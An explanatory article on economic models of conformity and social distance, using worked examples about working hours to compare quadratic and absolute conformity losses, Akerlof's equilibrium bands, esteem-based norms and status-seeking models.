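# Personal utility against conformity to the social average: models of social distance in individual choice

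## What does a person give up, and gain, by staying close to the group?

In economics, models of conformity describe a person who cares about both what a choice is worth to her in itself and how far it is from what other people choose. Economists use these models to explain the common finding that people tend to behave like those around them. *Social Norms in Networks* (Ushchev and Zenou, 2019) lists education, crime, obesity, performance at work and tax evasion among the areas where researchers have found this.

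Models of social distance are needed only for some choices. Akerlof (1997), in *Social Distance and Social Decisions*, points out that a person's friends and relatives are affected by how long she stays at school, whom she marries and whether she has children, but not by whether she buys apples or oranges. The choices that affect them also affect her place among them. Working hours are a more everyday example. Someone who stays at work long after her colleagues have left, or leaves long before them, may like her hours but still dislike being the odd one out.

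The models write her utility, the economist's measure of how well off she is by her own lights, as a difference:

utility = private utility − conformity loss

Private utility is what a worker's hours are worth to her apart from what anyone else does: the pay, the interest of the work, and the tiredness. Her ideal choice is the number of hours that maximizes private utility. The conformity loss grows with the distance between her hours and a reference point, usually the average of a reference group. Grodner and Kniesner (2005), in *Social Interactions in Labor Supply*, define that group loosely as any set of other people a worker refers to when deciding how much to work. The gap between her hours and theirs is an example of social distance.

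### An example with numbers

Suppose her ideal is a ten-hour day and her colleagues average six hours. Let x be the hours she works, let her private utility be −(x − 10)²/2, and let her conformity loss be (x − 6)²/2. (The zero point of such a scale means nothing; only differences matter.)

If she works her ideal ten hours, she gives up no private utility but bears a conformity loss of 8. Going home an hour earlier lowers her private utility by only 0.5, because a small change near the ideal hardly matters, and it cuts the conformity loss by 3.5. Cutting a second hour lowers her private utility by 1.5 and the conformity loss by 2.5, so she still gains. Cutting a third would lower her private utility by 2.5 and the conformity loss by only 1.5, so she stops at eight hours, having given up 2 units of private utility to avoid 6 units of conformity loss. Eight hours is her best reply, the choice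 that gives her the most utility given what she expects the others to do.

Halfway is the answer here only because the two parts count equally. To let the balance vary, multiply the conformity loss by a weight θ, her taste for conformity. Her best reply is then a weighted average of her ideal and the reference point:

x = (1 − λ) · 10 + λ · 6, where λ = θ/(1 + θ)

| Taste for conformity θ | Weight on the group λ | Best reply (hours) | Private utility given up | Conformity loss that remains |
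|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

The last column rises and then falls. Someone with a strong taste for conformity ends up so near the group that the remaining distance hardly bothers her, and nearly all she sacrifices is hours she would rather have spent differently. An observer who saw only that she kept the same hours as everyone else could easily conclude that she had given up nothing.

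A strong taste for conformity also makes her respond less to everything else. If a pay rise moves her ideal from ten hours to twelve, she works one hour more when θ is 1 and half an hour more when θ is 3. Grodner and Kniesner find the same in a more elaborate model of wages and spending. As the taste for conformity grows without limit, hours settle at the group's average and stop responding to the wage.

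Ushchev and Zenou use this formula for the best reply and describe the utility function behind it as economists' standard way to model conformity. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026) extends the averaging property beyond quadratic private utility to any private payoff that has a single peak and falls more and more steeply on both sides. For a given reference point, the best reply is still a weighted average, with a rescaled weight that rises with the taste for conformity.

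### When the others are choosing too

So far we have treated the six hours as fixed. In a real office they are other people's choices, and those people may adjust their hours in response to Ada's. In the smallest case, two colleagues, Ada and Ben, are each other's whole reference group. Ada's ideal is ten hours, Ben's is six, and θ is 1 for both. If Ben works six hours, Ada's best reply is eight. But Ben's best reply to eight is seven, Ada's best reply to seven is eight and a half, and so on in shrinking steps until Ada works 8 hours 40 minutes and Ben works 7 hours 20 minutes. At that point neither wants to change. A set of choices in which each is a best reply to the others is called a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium.

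When Ada goes home a little earlier, she narrows the gap between herself and Ben. She takes into account how the smaller gap affects her, but not how it affects Ben. An effect of one person's choice on another's utility that the chooser ignores is called an externality, and it can be positive or negative. Ushchev and Zenou show that extra effort by one person helps a neighbour who is already above her own reference point, because it brings the reference point up towards her, and harms a neighbour who is below it. Ben is below his, so each extra minute Ada stays hurts him.

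The first best is the set of choices that maximizes the sum of everyone's utility. For Ada and Ben, it is 8 hours 24 minutes and 7 hours 36 minutes, which means each moves sixteen minutes toward the other from equilibrium. Their combined losses fall from about 3.6 to 3.2. So in equilibrium Ada and Ben stay too far apart, even though both want to be close. This calculation rests on two disputable assumptions, that Ada's utility can be added to Ben's and that a dislike of standing out deserves the same weight as a dislike of long hours.

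### Other motives that produce the same behaviour

People in an office may all drift towards the same hours even if none of them minds being different. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained that their colleagues were using the word "group" for several kinds of influence at once, and drew a distinction that the field still uses. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations" of another. Informational influence is an influence to accept what one learns from another "as evidence about reality".

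The conformity loss represents normative conformity. *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs* (Patel and Cartwright, 2009) describes a person as conforming normatively when departing from the group would bring her guilt, a loss of reputation or some other harm. In informational conformity, she loses nothing by being different, but she is unsure what her ideal choice is and uses other people's choices to help work it out.

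A new employee might guess that a ten-hour day is best for her. She sees her colleagues leave after six hours, thinks their judgement is as good as hers, and settles on eight. The worker in the first example also chose eight hours, but this one believes eight is right for her and feels no strain. If both then find out that ten hours really is best for them, the learner moves to ten while the conformist stays at eight. Without such new information, the two can be impossible to tell apart. Ushchev and Zenou prove that their conformity model makes the same predictions about behaviour as the average result of a simple process in which people learn from their neighbours.

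Another way to separate normative from informational conformity is to have people answer in private. *Majority rules*, a review, describes normative conformity as a way to win acceptance and informational conformity as a way to form accurate beliefs. People have less reason to conform for acceptance when their answers are private. Deutsch and Gerard thought the two influences commonly occur together, though a person can say something she doesn't believe in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

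Status seeking can also make people follow each other, even though a status seeker wants to be ahead of others rather than beside them. Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, show why people who want to be different may find it rational to imitate. Their result requires utility to be concave in the comparison, which means that each further step ahead of the others is worth less than the one before. When the others advance, a person's lead shrinks, so an extra step ahead becomes more valuable to her and she works longer to regain some of the lead.

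Suppose a status seeker has the same ideal of ten hours as the conformist, and a lead of g hours over her colleagues is worth 4g − g²/2 to her, for leads of up to four hours. Her best reply is 7 hours plus half the average, while the conformist's, with θ at 1, is 5 hours plus half the average. If the average rises from six hours to eight, the status seeker goes from ten hours to eleven and the conformist from eight to nine. A researcher who measured only how strongly each responds to the group would get the same figure, one half, for both.

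A conformist who works longer than her colleagues is better off when they start to catch up with her, while a status seeker is worse off. *Conspicuous Work* (Collewet, de Grip and de Koning, 2015) tests for this difference among 3,042 Dutch men, who worked about a tenth of an hour more for each extra hour their male acquaintances worked. Either motive could explain that pattern, but the men were also less happy when their acquaintances worked more, and no less happy when their own hours were far from their acquaintances' hours, which favours status. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that envy and pride explained laboratory spending on a purely decorative good better than conformity did. Neither result rules out a taste for conformity elsewhere, since one would expect rivalry over working hours and visible purchases.

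Finally, people may do the same thing because doing it together is more useful or more pleasant. People enjoy an afternoon off more, for example, when their friends are also free. Patel and Cartwright call this convention and distinguish it from normative conformity. The two affect working hours differently in Grodner and Kniesner's model. A benefit from working when others work raises everyone's hours, whereas conformity moves both long and short hours towards the average.

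### Choices in building the model

The worked example made the conformity loss quadratic, so the pull towards the group weakens as a person nears the average and is zero once she reaches it. With an absolute loss, a fixed amount d for every hour of distance from the average, the pull stays constant until she reaches it. If d is 2, the worker again chooses eight hours. If d is 4 or more, she chooses exactly six, the group average, which she never quite reaches under the quadratic loss, however large θ is. Akerlof regards the quadratic form as a special case, because the absolute form can allow a whole range of averages to sustain themselves. The loss may also depend on direction, and one formula that Freer and colleagues test allows falling below the average to hurt more than rising above it.

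The reference point might be the average of a whole population, a workplace or a handful of friends, and researchers rarely observe which. Many studies of working hours build the group from people of similar age, education or address, while Collewet and colleagues used a survey in which men reported how long their own acquaintances worked. A person's loss also depends on whether she measures her distance from the average or from each member separately. Suppose half of her colleagues work four hours and half work eight. The average is still six and her best reply is still eight under either measure, and Ushchev and Zenou show that the two measures give the same best reply in general. But if she minds her distance from each colleague, she bears an extra loss of 2 whatever hours she works, because she cannot be close to both halves at once. Researchers could not detect this loss from her behaviour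 alone.

People's choices also depend on whether they respond to the past average or to the one they expect. Suppose everyone in an office has an ideal of ten hours and a θ of 1, but last month's average was six because of an old rule. If people respond to the past average, they work eight hours this month, nine the next and nine and a half the month after. If each correctly foresees what the others will do, they all work ten hours this month. In the models of *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions* (2019), how far forward-looking people are willing to conform also depends on how long they expect to be among the same colleagues.

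Some choices leave no room for compromise. If the office offers only a six-hour and a ten-hour shift, the worker cannot settle on eight hours. When all her colleagues work the short shift, she takes the long one if θ, her taste for conformity, is below 1 and the short one if it is above 1, so a slight change in θ around 1 moves her by four hours. Her decision also depends on how many colleagues choose each shift. With θ at 2, she takes the long shift once more than a quarter of them do. *Heterogeneity in peer effects for binary outcomes* (2025) lets the taste for conformity differ between the two actions, so being the only smoker among one's friends may carry a larger or smaller penalty than being the only non-smoker.

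## What happens when everyone wants to match the same average?

If everyone in an office has the same ideal of a ten-hour day and compares herself with the office average, they could all work ten hours and match each other perfectly. Akerlof used two very small models to show that they may all end up working a different number of hours. In one model people want to be ahead of the average, and in the other they want to be close to it.

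Both models give a choice x the private utility −ax² + bx + c. Here b is the value per unit of the first small amount of x, a sets how quickly that value falls as x increases, and c doesn't affect which choice is best. The ideal choice is b/(2a). If x is hours of work, a = 1/2 and b = 10, the ideal is ten hours, and a worker who misses it by one hour loses 0.5 units of private utility.

### Wanting to be ahead

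In the status model, utility is

U = −d(x̄ − x) − ax² + bx + c

where x̄ is what everyone else chooses and d is the weight on status. A worker loses d for every hour by which she falls behind the others and gains d for every hour by which she leads them. An extra hour is therefore always worth d more to her than its private value, and she keeps adding hours until she reaches (b + d)/2a. If d is 2, she works twelve hours.

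Her colleagues do the same, so each of them gives up 2 units of private utility and nobody gets ahead. Akerlof compares this to overfishing, where each crew ignores how its catch affects the others. The excess is d/2a, which is two hours here, and it is always in the same direction.

These status seekers all behave alike without copying each other. If the average rose from eight hours to eleven, each would still choose twelve, because each extra hour is worth the same to her whatever the average is. Clark and Oswald prove this for any linear status term. If each further step ahead is worth more than the last, people do the opposite of the group.

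### Wanting to be close

The conformity model puts an absolute conformity loss in place of the status term:

U = −d|x − x̄| − ax² + bx + c

The vertical bars mean distance in either direction, and d is now her taste for conformity. Suppose again that d is 2. While she is below the average, more time at work brings her closer to her colleagues, so each extra hour is worth 2 more than its private value. Once she is above it, more time takes her further away, so each extra hour is worth 2 less than its private value. The value of an extra hour therefore drops by 4 when she reaches the average.

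| Office average | Value of extra time just below the average (per hour) | Value just above it (per hour) | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | −4 | 12 |
| 14 | −2 | −6 | 12 |

She stays at the average if extra time is worth having just below it and not worth having just above it. In symbols, b − 2ax̄ + d must be at least zero and b − 2ax̄ − d at most zero, which together give

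(b − d)/2a ≤ x̄ ≤ (b + d)/2a

In this office the band runs from eight hours to twelve. Since everyone is alike, every point in it is an equilibrium. If they all work eight hours, they will keep working eight, and the same is true of eleven and a quarter. A stronger taste for conformity widens the band, and a private utility that falls more steeply narrows it.

Conformity can therefore leave people doing too little as well as too much, by up to d/2a. In the eight-hour office, nobody bears any conformity loss, yet everyone is 2 units worse off than if they all worked ten hours. A worker would be worse off moving to ten hours alone, because she would gain 2 units of private utility but take on a conformity loss of 4.

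They could escape if they all came to expect each other to work ten hours, because ten hours is also an equilibrium. The status seekers, however, would need some way to enforce an agreement to work ten hours, because anyone who broke it and worked twelve would gain 4 in status and lose only 2 in private utility.

### Why a pay rise may change nothing

Suppose the office works ten hours and a pay rise lifts b from 10 to 11. Everyone's ideal is now eleven hours, and the band runs from nine to thirteen. Ten hours is still inside the band, so nobody changes her hours. Akerlof writes that within the band a small change in a, b, c or d has "literally no effect" on the equilibrium.

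Akerlof argues that people don't necessarily pursue an activity, such as education, until the cost of one more unit equals its benefit, though economists often say they do and the claim sounds like a truism. At the average, one more unit and one unit less have quite different effects on a conformist's utility, so she can have good reason not to move either way.

A big enough change does alter hours. If b rises to 13, the band becomes eleven to fifteen. Workers who take the current average as given then move from ten hours to eleven, the nearest edge. If the employer later withdraws the rise, the band returns to eight to twelve, but the workers stay at eleven. A temporary incentive can have a permanent effect, and two offices with the same pay and the same tastes can keep different hours because of something that happened years ago.

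Farm contracts may be a real case of choices that respond too little to circumstances. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2001) studied Illinois contracts in which a landowner and a tenant share the crop, and found the terms much more uniform than economic conditions would warrant. They explain this with a model in which the two sides weigh expected returns against conformity with local practice. The model differs from Akerlof's and produces areas of nearly uniform terms, with abrupt changes at the boundaries. The terms could also be uniform without any pressure to conform, if one simple split is a good contract for many kinds of farm.

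### Why a quadratic loss leaves only one equilibrium

The whole band disappears if the conformity loss is quadratic. Suppose everyone works eight hours and one worker considers staying six minutes longer, which would add about 0.195 to her private utility. Under the absolute loss with d = 2, staying brings a conformity loss of 0.2, so she goes home. Under a quadratic loss of θ(x − x̄)²/2 with θ = 1, the loss is only 0.005, so she stays. Her colleagues do the same, the average rises, and staying a few minutes past the new average brings an equally small conformity loss.

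If everyone responds to the previous round's average, the office's average drifts towards ten hours. A stronger taste for conformity slows this drift but cannot stop it. With θ at 9, the average moves only from 8 hours to 8.2 in the first round and takes seven rounds to close half the gap. The only equilibrium is still the ideal, b/2a.

Incentives also regain their full effect when they apply to everyone. A worker who strongly wants to conform responds little to a pay rise that only she receives. But if a general pay rise lifts everyone's ideal from ten hours to twelve, each small increase in hours raises the average that the others are trying to match, until they all work twelve.

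Akerlof treats the quadratic loss, whose pull fades to nothing at the average, as a special case. He notes that a strict analogy with gravity would instead make the pull infinite at zero distance. Economists have still mostly chosen the quadratic form. *Quantile Peer Effect Models* (2025), which replaces the average with other points in the distribution of friends' choices, cites Akerlof for a quadratic term. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* also builds its main formulas on one. The quadratic form conveniently gives a simple best reply, but in an office of identical people it also rules out, by assumption, everyone getting stuck at the wrong choice.

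Which form is better depends on whether other people notice small differences. Leaving five minutes before one's colleagues probably passes without comment in most offices, which suits the quadratic loss. The quadratic loss fits less well at a funeral, where wearing the wrong colour may draw nearly as much disapproval as wearing entirely the wrong clothes.

### When people have different ideals

Everyone in these two models is alike. Akerlof next models three people in different social positions to explain why groups stay apart. The calculations below, which are not from his paper, extend his conformity model to a large office whose workers have different ideals but compare themselves with the same average. A worker with ideal t has private utility −(x − t)²/2.

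With a quadratic loss, each person moves the same fraction λ of the way from her ideal to the average. If the average were above the mean ideal, people would make choices with a lower average, and if it were below, they would make choices with a higher one. The only equilibrium average is therefore the mean ideal. Suppose ideals are spread evenly from zero to ten hours of work and θ is 1. The average is then five hours, choices range from two and a half to seven and a half, and almost nobody works exactly five.

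With an absolute loss and d = 2, a worker whose ideal is within two hours of the average works exactly the average number of hours. Anyone whose ideal is further away moves two hours towards the average. If the average is five hours, the 40% of the office with ideals between three and seven all work exactly five hours, and the rest are spread between two and eight.

Five is also the only average that can last. Suppose the average were four. People with ideals above six would choose more than four hours and people with ideals below two would choose less, but the first group is larger and would stay further from four. The average would therefore rise to 4.6, and then to 4.84 in the next round. So differences between people can remove the band even when the loss is absolute. If a pay rise lifted everyone's ideal by an hour, the average would rise by an hour too.

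Now suppose the ideals lie only between four and six hours. For any average in that range, nobody's ideal is more than two hours away, so everyone chooses exactly the average. There is again a band, from four to six. At an average of four, the people who wanted four hours give up nothing and the people who wanted six give up 2 units each, a kind of inefficiency that cannot arise when everyone is alike.

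In general, an office with evenly spread ideals can get stuck off centre if the highest and lowest ideals are less than twice d/2a apart, which here is four hours. Michaeli and Spiro (2015) prove a broader version of this condition in *Norm Conformity across Societies*.

### Who conforms under which kind of loss

Michaeli and Spiro study people who each hold a private opinion and must take a public position. Someone with ideal t who chooses x bears a total loss of

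|x − t|^α + K|x − x̄|^β

The first part is her discomfort at departing from her own view. The second is the conformity loss, weighted by K. Its reference point x̄, called the norm, is the average of the positions people take.

The exponents set the shape of each part. An exponent above 1 makes a loss convex, so small departures cause little loss and large ones cause a lot. An exponent below 1 makes it concave, so the first small departure causes most of the loss and going further adds little. Akerlof's conformity model has α = 2 and β = 1, and in the standard quadratic model both are 2. Michaeli and Spiro call a society liberal if its conformity loss is convex and strict if it is concave.

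| Discomfort at leaving one's own view | Conformity loss | People who nearly agree with the norm | People who strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Convex | Conform partly | Conform partly |
| Convex | Absolute | Conform fully | Conform partly |
| Convex | Concave | Conform fully | Conform partly |
| Absolute | Convex | Do not conform | Conform partly |
| Absolute | Concave | Conform fully | Do not conform |
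| Concave | Convex | Do not conform | Conform partly |
| Concave | More sharply concave | Conform fully | Do not conform |
| Concave | Less sharply concave, or absolute | Do not conform | Conform fully |

The table assumes that opinions range widely enough for both kinds of people to exist. When both losses are convex, everyone compromises. If the conformity loss has the higher exponent, people with extreme views move a larger share of the way to the norm than moderates do, and positions cluster at some distance on either side of it, so the society looks polarized. If the discomfort loss has the higher exponent, moderates move the larger share, and positions cluster around the norm.

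When the conformity loss is concave, a person gets little relief until she is very close to the norm, so compromise is often the worst choice. Harsh treatment of small deviations can therefore produce more open dissent. Suppose a woman's view lies one unit from the norm, and she loses 1 unit of utility for each unit by which she misstates it. In a strict society, with K at 0.8 and β at 1/2, she loses 1 unit of utility if she conforms fully, about 1.07 if she goes halfway, and 0.8 if she says what she thinks, so she says what she thinks. In a liberal society, with K unchanged and β at 2, the penalty is smaller at every distance short of one unit. Yet she moves more than a third of the way to the norm, because her first steps toward it reduce the penalty by more than the utility she loses by misstating her view.

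In the last row of the table, the only people who uphold the norm are those who dislike it most, a pattern that Michaeli and Spiro call an inversion of opinions. For someone with sharply concave discomfort, a small lie is nearly as bad as a big one. If she mostly agrees with the norm, the pressure on her is too mild to justify even a small lie. If she strongly disagrees, the pressure is heavy enough to make her lie, and since a bigger lie feels little worse, she conforms fully.

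Such a norm can also be far from the average private opinion. Suppose ideals are spread evenly from zero to ten and people switch to full conformity when the norm is more than two units away. Any norm between two and eight can then persist. Those who conform fully do not move the average away from the norm, and those who speak their minds are spread evenly on both sides of it. With Akerlof's loss and the same ideals, only a norm of five could persist.

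There is little evidence on the actual shape of the loss. Michaeli and Spiro cite experiments on contributions to a common pot, in which participants could punish people who had given a different amount. In Copenhagen, Bonn and Melbourne, punishment rose convexly with the size of the difference, while in Riyadh and Muscat it rose concavely.

They also ran a rough test on survey data from 16 mainly Muslim countries, taking prayer five times a day as the norm. They counted a country as stricter if more of its people agreed that their own religion is the only acceptable one. As their model predicts, more people in stricter countries were at one of the two extremes, praying several times a day or practically never. But the relationship came from those who prayed often, and the share who practically never prayed hardly varied with strictness. They urge caution because the correlation is across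 so few countries.

### Distance from the average or from each person

All these results assume that people mind their distance from the average, even if nobody chooses it. The worker in the earlier example has colleagues split evenly between four hours and eight. If she instead minds her distance from each of them, and the loss is concave, six hours is the worst choice between four and eight. She would be two hours from everyone, whereas at four or eight she would match half of them exactly. Michaeli and Spiro use a similar example in *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms* (2015) to argue that economists should calculate the pressure from each person separately and then add it up.

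With an absolute loss, adding up the gaps also changes the position people are pulled towards. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) describes people whose only loss comes from disagreeing with their neighbours. When that loss is the sum of the absolute gaps, each person's best position is a weighted median of her neighbours' opinions, the point with half the total weight on either side, rather than their average. *Long-Time and Short-Time Dynamics in a Weighted-Median Opinion Model on Networks* (2024) points out a possible weakness of this rule: people never compromise and simply replace their opinion with the median.

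This change breaks up the cluster in the office with ideals from zero to ten, where 40% of people worked exactly five hours. If each worker cares about her distance from every colleague, the penalty for leaving the cluster depends on how many people are in it. Someone who leaves by working longer moves away from the 40% in the cluster and the 30% below it, but towards the 30% above. The net penalty is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 per hour, compared with 2 before. Only people whose ideals are within 0.8 hours of five, or 16% of the office, would stay. With only 16% in the cluster, the penalty is smaller still, so more people leave, until there is no cluster. In the resulting equilibrium, choices are spread evenly from two hours to eight.

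Michaeli and Spiro prove a more general result for people whose tastes all differ. If the pressure between each pair of people is convex, as a quadratic loss is, no group of any size does exactly the same thing. If it is concave, a shared norm can exist, provided people care enough about matching each other. The office with ideals between four and six has the same band whether people measure their distance from the average or from each colleague, because the two distances are equal when everyone works the same hours.

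## Why would people pay to be near the average?

So far the conformity loss has been an assumption. Its shape determines whether an office can get stuck at hours that suit nobody and whether anyone keeps exactly to the average, so its origin matters. Some economists trace it to punishment and some to the wish for esteem. Others show that people can behave like conformists without wanting to be alike.

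### Custom and punishment

Akerlof's *A theory of social custom, of which unemployment may be one consequence* (1980) begins with the puzzle of why customs that cost people money survive. One might expect such a custom to die out, because even if everybody believes in it, a few people with unusual tastes will break it for the gain. Their example weakens the belief, and people who see many breaches are less likely to teach the custom to their children. More people then break it, until the custom disappears.

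Akerlof argues that people follow a custom because breaking it would damage their reputation. The damage is small when few people believe in the custom, but it can outweigh the gain from breaking it when most people do. The same society can therefore be stable with or without the custom. His main example is a wage that is considered fair but is too high for everyone who wants a job to find one. Unemployed workers would accept less, but employers keep paying the customary wage to protect their reputation, so unemployment persists.

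Stephen Jones studied norms of effort at work in *The Economics of Conformism* (1984). As in the models above, workers weigh their own ideal against a wish to conform to the group's average. This wish can turn a chance event into a tradition, because newcomers adapt to the veterans and later set the standard for the next newcomers. The tradition fades under a quadratic loss, but under an absolute loss it can persist after everyone who had a reason for it has left.

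If one of ten equal partners works an extra hour and adds $100 to the profits, she receives only $10, so each partner is tempted to leave the effort to the others. The other nine have a motive to pressure her to stay, because they share the remaining $90. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992), by Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear, examines how shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring can give partners a reason to work hard.

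Unlike guilt, shame depends on being seen by others. A partner who fears only shame will leave early when the office is empty, while one who would feel guilty about leaving will stay.

Pressure of this kind doesn't always pull people towards the average. Partners who share the profits have no reason to punish someone for working longer than they do. Huck, Kübler and Weibull (2010), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in Firms*, show that the same norm, which favours whatever is best for the workers as a group, can raise output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the firm pays. Workers on a team bonus want a colleague to stay an extra hour because it helps them too, but they want her to go home if only the best performer wins a prize, since her extra hour then hurts their chances.

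Patel and Cartwright object that many models of custom assume a sudden loss of reputation at the smallest breach. They write that this assumption "does effectively engineer conformity rather than explain it". In other models, the loss grows smoothly with the size of the breach, but they argue that these models can explain only norms that match what people admire, and some norms are unpopular enough that most people would rather change them.

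### Esteem for what a person seems to be

Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, derived the sudden loss instead of assuming it. In his model, people want others to think well of their character or tastes, which others can only infer from their actions.

Patel and Cartwright work through a version about working hours. Each worker's ideal lies somewhere between 0 and 20 hours a day, all values are equally likely, and only she knows her own. Her colleagues most admire someone whose ideal is ten hours. They might think a person with a lower ideal lazy, and suspect a person with a higher one of neglecting her family. If t is her ideal, x is the hours she works and b is the ideal that her colleagues attribute to her, her utility is

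−(x − t)² − E(10 − b)²

where E is the weight she puts on esteem. The second term, her loss of esteem, contains neither her hours nor the office average. Her hours affect it only because her colleagues use them to guess b.

Suppose first that E is 0.25. Workers with different ideals then work different hours, so their colleagues can deduce each person's ideal exactly. Someone whose ideal is five hours works about six and a half. This doesn't mislead her colleagues, because they know that people who work six and a half hours would rather work five. But if she worked only five, they would think her ideal was even lower, because people with lower ideals also work longer than they would like.

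When E is higher, everyone moves further towards ten hours. Above 0.25 there is no longer enough room below ten for all the workers with low ideals to keep different hours, and those nearest the middle start working identical hours. Solving the example for a norm of exactly ten hours gives these results:

| Weight on esteem E | Ideals of those who work exactly ten hours | Share of the office |
|---|---|---|
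| 0.25 or less | Only ten | Practically none |
| 0.5 | 6.9 to 13.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.9 to 18.1 | 81% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 to 19.2 | 92% |
| 1.5 or more | 0 to 20 | 100% |

With E at 1, a worker who keeps to the norm loses about 22 units of esteem, because her colleagues know only that her ideal is between 1.9 and 18.1 hours. Nobody in the office leaves ten minutes early, so her colleagues wouldn't expect her to. Bernheim assumes that people attribute an unexpected choice to whoever had most to gain from it, which here is someone with an ideal of 1.9 hours. Leaving ten minutes early therefore raises her loss of esteem to about 65, even though the utility function has no abrupt changes.

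People with extreme ideals still don't conform. A worker whose ideal is one hour would lose about 103 units in total by working ten hours, but about 95 by working 4.7 hours and letting her colleagues see what she is like.

The norm can differ from the choice that people admire. With E at 1.25, Patel and Cartwright show an equilibrium in which the norm is 10.5 hours and everyone whose ideal is two hours or more follows it. Even a worker whose ideal is ten hours, which is what her colleagues admire, stays the extra half hour, because if she left after ten hours they would take her for someone who wanted to work two.

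This account makes two predictions that an ordinary taste for closeness does not. With E at 1 and a norm of ten hours, it predicts that nobody works between 6.6 and ten hours. An absolute conformity loss leaves no such gap when ideals are evenly spread. The penalty should also disappear when colleagues know a person's ideal from something other than her hours. If they all know that she leaves early to look after a sick child, her hours give them no reason to think her lazy.

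Patel and Cartwright give the example of parents who divide their estate equally because slightly unequal bequests might make one child feel much less loved than that child really is.

One weakness of the theory is that it usually allows a range of norms, and that range depends on the rule people use to interpret unexpected behaviour. The theory also has trouble explaining norms about voting, since nobody else sees how a person votes. Defenders answer that voters may imagine someone watching, or may want to prove something to themselves.

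Patel and Cartwright's own worry is that the model expects too much of observers. People often take behaviour at face value and underestimate the social pressure behind it. If every colleague simply assumed that someone who works x hours likes working x hours, b would equal x, and utility would become

−(x − t)² − E(10 − x)²

This is the quadratic model again, with the admired choice replacing the average as the reference point. Everyone moves part of the way to ten hours, and no group forms there. Patel and Cartwright find that when some observers are naive in this way, norms are less likely to arise and fewer choices can become norms.

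Who imitates whom also depends on the model's assumptions. In the example, the people furthest from the admired type are the first to stay out. *A Theory of Hypocrisy* uses Bernheim's framework to find conditions under which the most despised people instead pretend to be the most revered, as when a dispensable office worker tries to look very busy. Robert Akerlof (2015), in *Value Formation*, adds self-esteem to the esteem of others. People win their peers' esteem by sharing their values, but they may think better of themselves if they hold different ones, so a group can lead its members to reject its values as well as adopt them.

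### How conformity can spread when it helps nobody

Bernheim treats the weight people place on esteem as fixed, which makes it hard to explain why very similar groups differ. Cartwright (2005), in *On the Emergence of Social Conformity*, gives the example of university departments. In some, nearly all the men wear suits; in others, nearly all dress casually; and in still others, they wear what they like.

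In one model, each person decides whether to conform. Conformists follow the norm and esteem other people according to how they behave, while non-conformists do as they please and esteem everyone equally. The model has an equilibrium in which nobody conforms, because conforming would win no esteem, and another in which everybody conforms, because a person who refused would lose a lot of it.

The conformist equilibrium can be worse for every single person. Suppose that E is 1.5 in the office above, so that conformists all work ten hours. Their colleagues can then learn nothing about anyone's ideal, and each worker loses 50 units of esteem. That includes the worker whose ideal is ten hours, because nobody can tell her apart from the rest. If they all ignored each other's hours, nobody would lose anything. (This comparison treats esteem purely as something to lose. If admiration were a benefit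 in itself, some workers might prefer the conformist office.)

Conformity can spread anyway. Suppose that 1% of the workers conform. A worker who joins them avoids losing one unit of esteem, which is enough reason to conform for anyone whose ideal is within an hour of ten. These people are 10% of the office. Once 10% conform, the gain in esteem is ten times larger, which is enough for everyone within about 3.2 hours of ten. The share rises to 32%, then 56%, then 75%, and continues towards 100%. Each worker responds sensibly to what the others did last time, and no one compares the two equilibria.

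The process can also run in reverse. Cartwright (2007) shows in *On the Emergence of Social Norms* that the result depends on how many people have ideals near the norm and how sharply social approval falls when someone departs from it. The most likely norms are those that require little of a large part of the population. In the 2005 model, people also need to agree on what the norm would be. If there are two possible norms, someone who conforms too early may give up her ideal and still not match the norm, so conformity is less likely to spread.

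### Following others without wanting to be like them

Clark and Oswald's status seekers, who want to be ahead, follow the group when each further step ahead is worth less than the one before. The proof takes two steps. Let x be a worker's hours, x̄ the others' average, v(x − x̄) the value of her lead, s the weight she puts on it and p(x) everything else she cares about, including the effort. Her utility is

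U = s·v(x − x̄) + p(x)

At her best choice, a few more minutes of work neither raise nor lower her utility:

s·v′(x − x̄) + p′(x) = 0

Now let the others work slightly longer. For this equation to keep holding, her own hours must change at the rate

dx/dx̄ = s·v″ / (s·v″ + p″)

Here v″ measures how the value of an extra step ahead changes as her lead grows, and p″ does the same for the rest of her utility. The denominator must be negative for her choice to be the best one. If v″ is negative, the fraction is positive and she follows the others. If v″ is zero, she ignores them, and if it is positive, she moves in the opposite direction. For the status seeker in the first section, s·v″ and p″ are both −1, which gives the response of one half. If p″ is zero, she follows the others hour for hour.

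Clark and Oswald also consider people who compare ratios, so that working twelve hours when others work ten feels the same as working six when others work five. These people follow the group only if the value of status diminishes fast enough. If that value is the logarithm of x/x̄, it does diminish, but the average has no effect on how many hours they choose to work.

People may converge on a single choice even though each wants to stand out. Smaldino and Epstein (2014), in *Social Conformity Despite Individual Preferences for Distinctiveness*, measure distinctness in standard deviations, which describe how spread out a group is. They reason that a dark grey suit may stand out in an office where everyone wears black, but attracting notice in Times Square takes something far more flamboyant.

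If two colleagues work six and ten hours, their average is eight and the standard deviation is two. Suppose each wants to be one standard deviation above the average, so both aim for ten hours. If each moves halfway to her target, they work eight and ten hours, then nine and ten, then nine and a half and ten. They converge because they share a target, which stays at ten because the standard deviation shrinks as the average rises. If each wants to be three standard deviations above the average, they converge at fourteen hours, so a stronger wish to stand out makes them work longer but doesn't keep their hours different.

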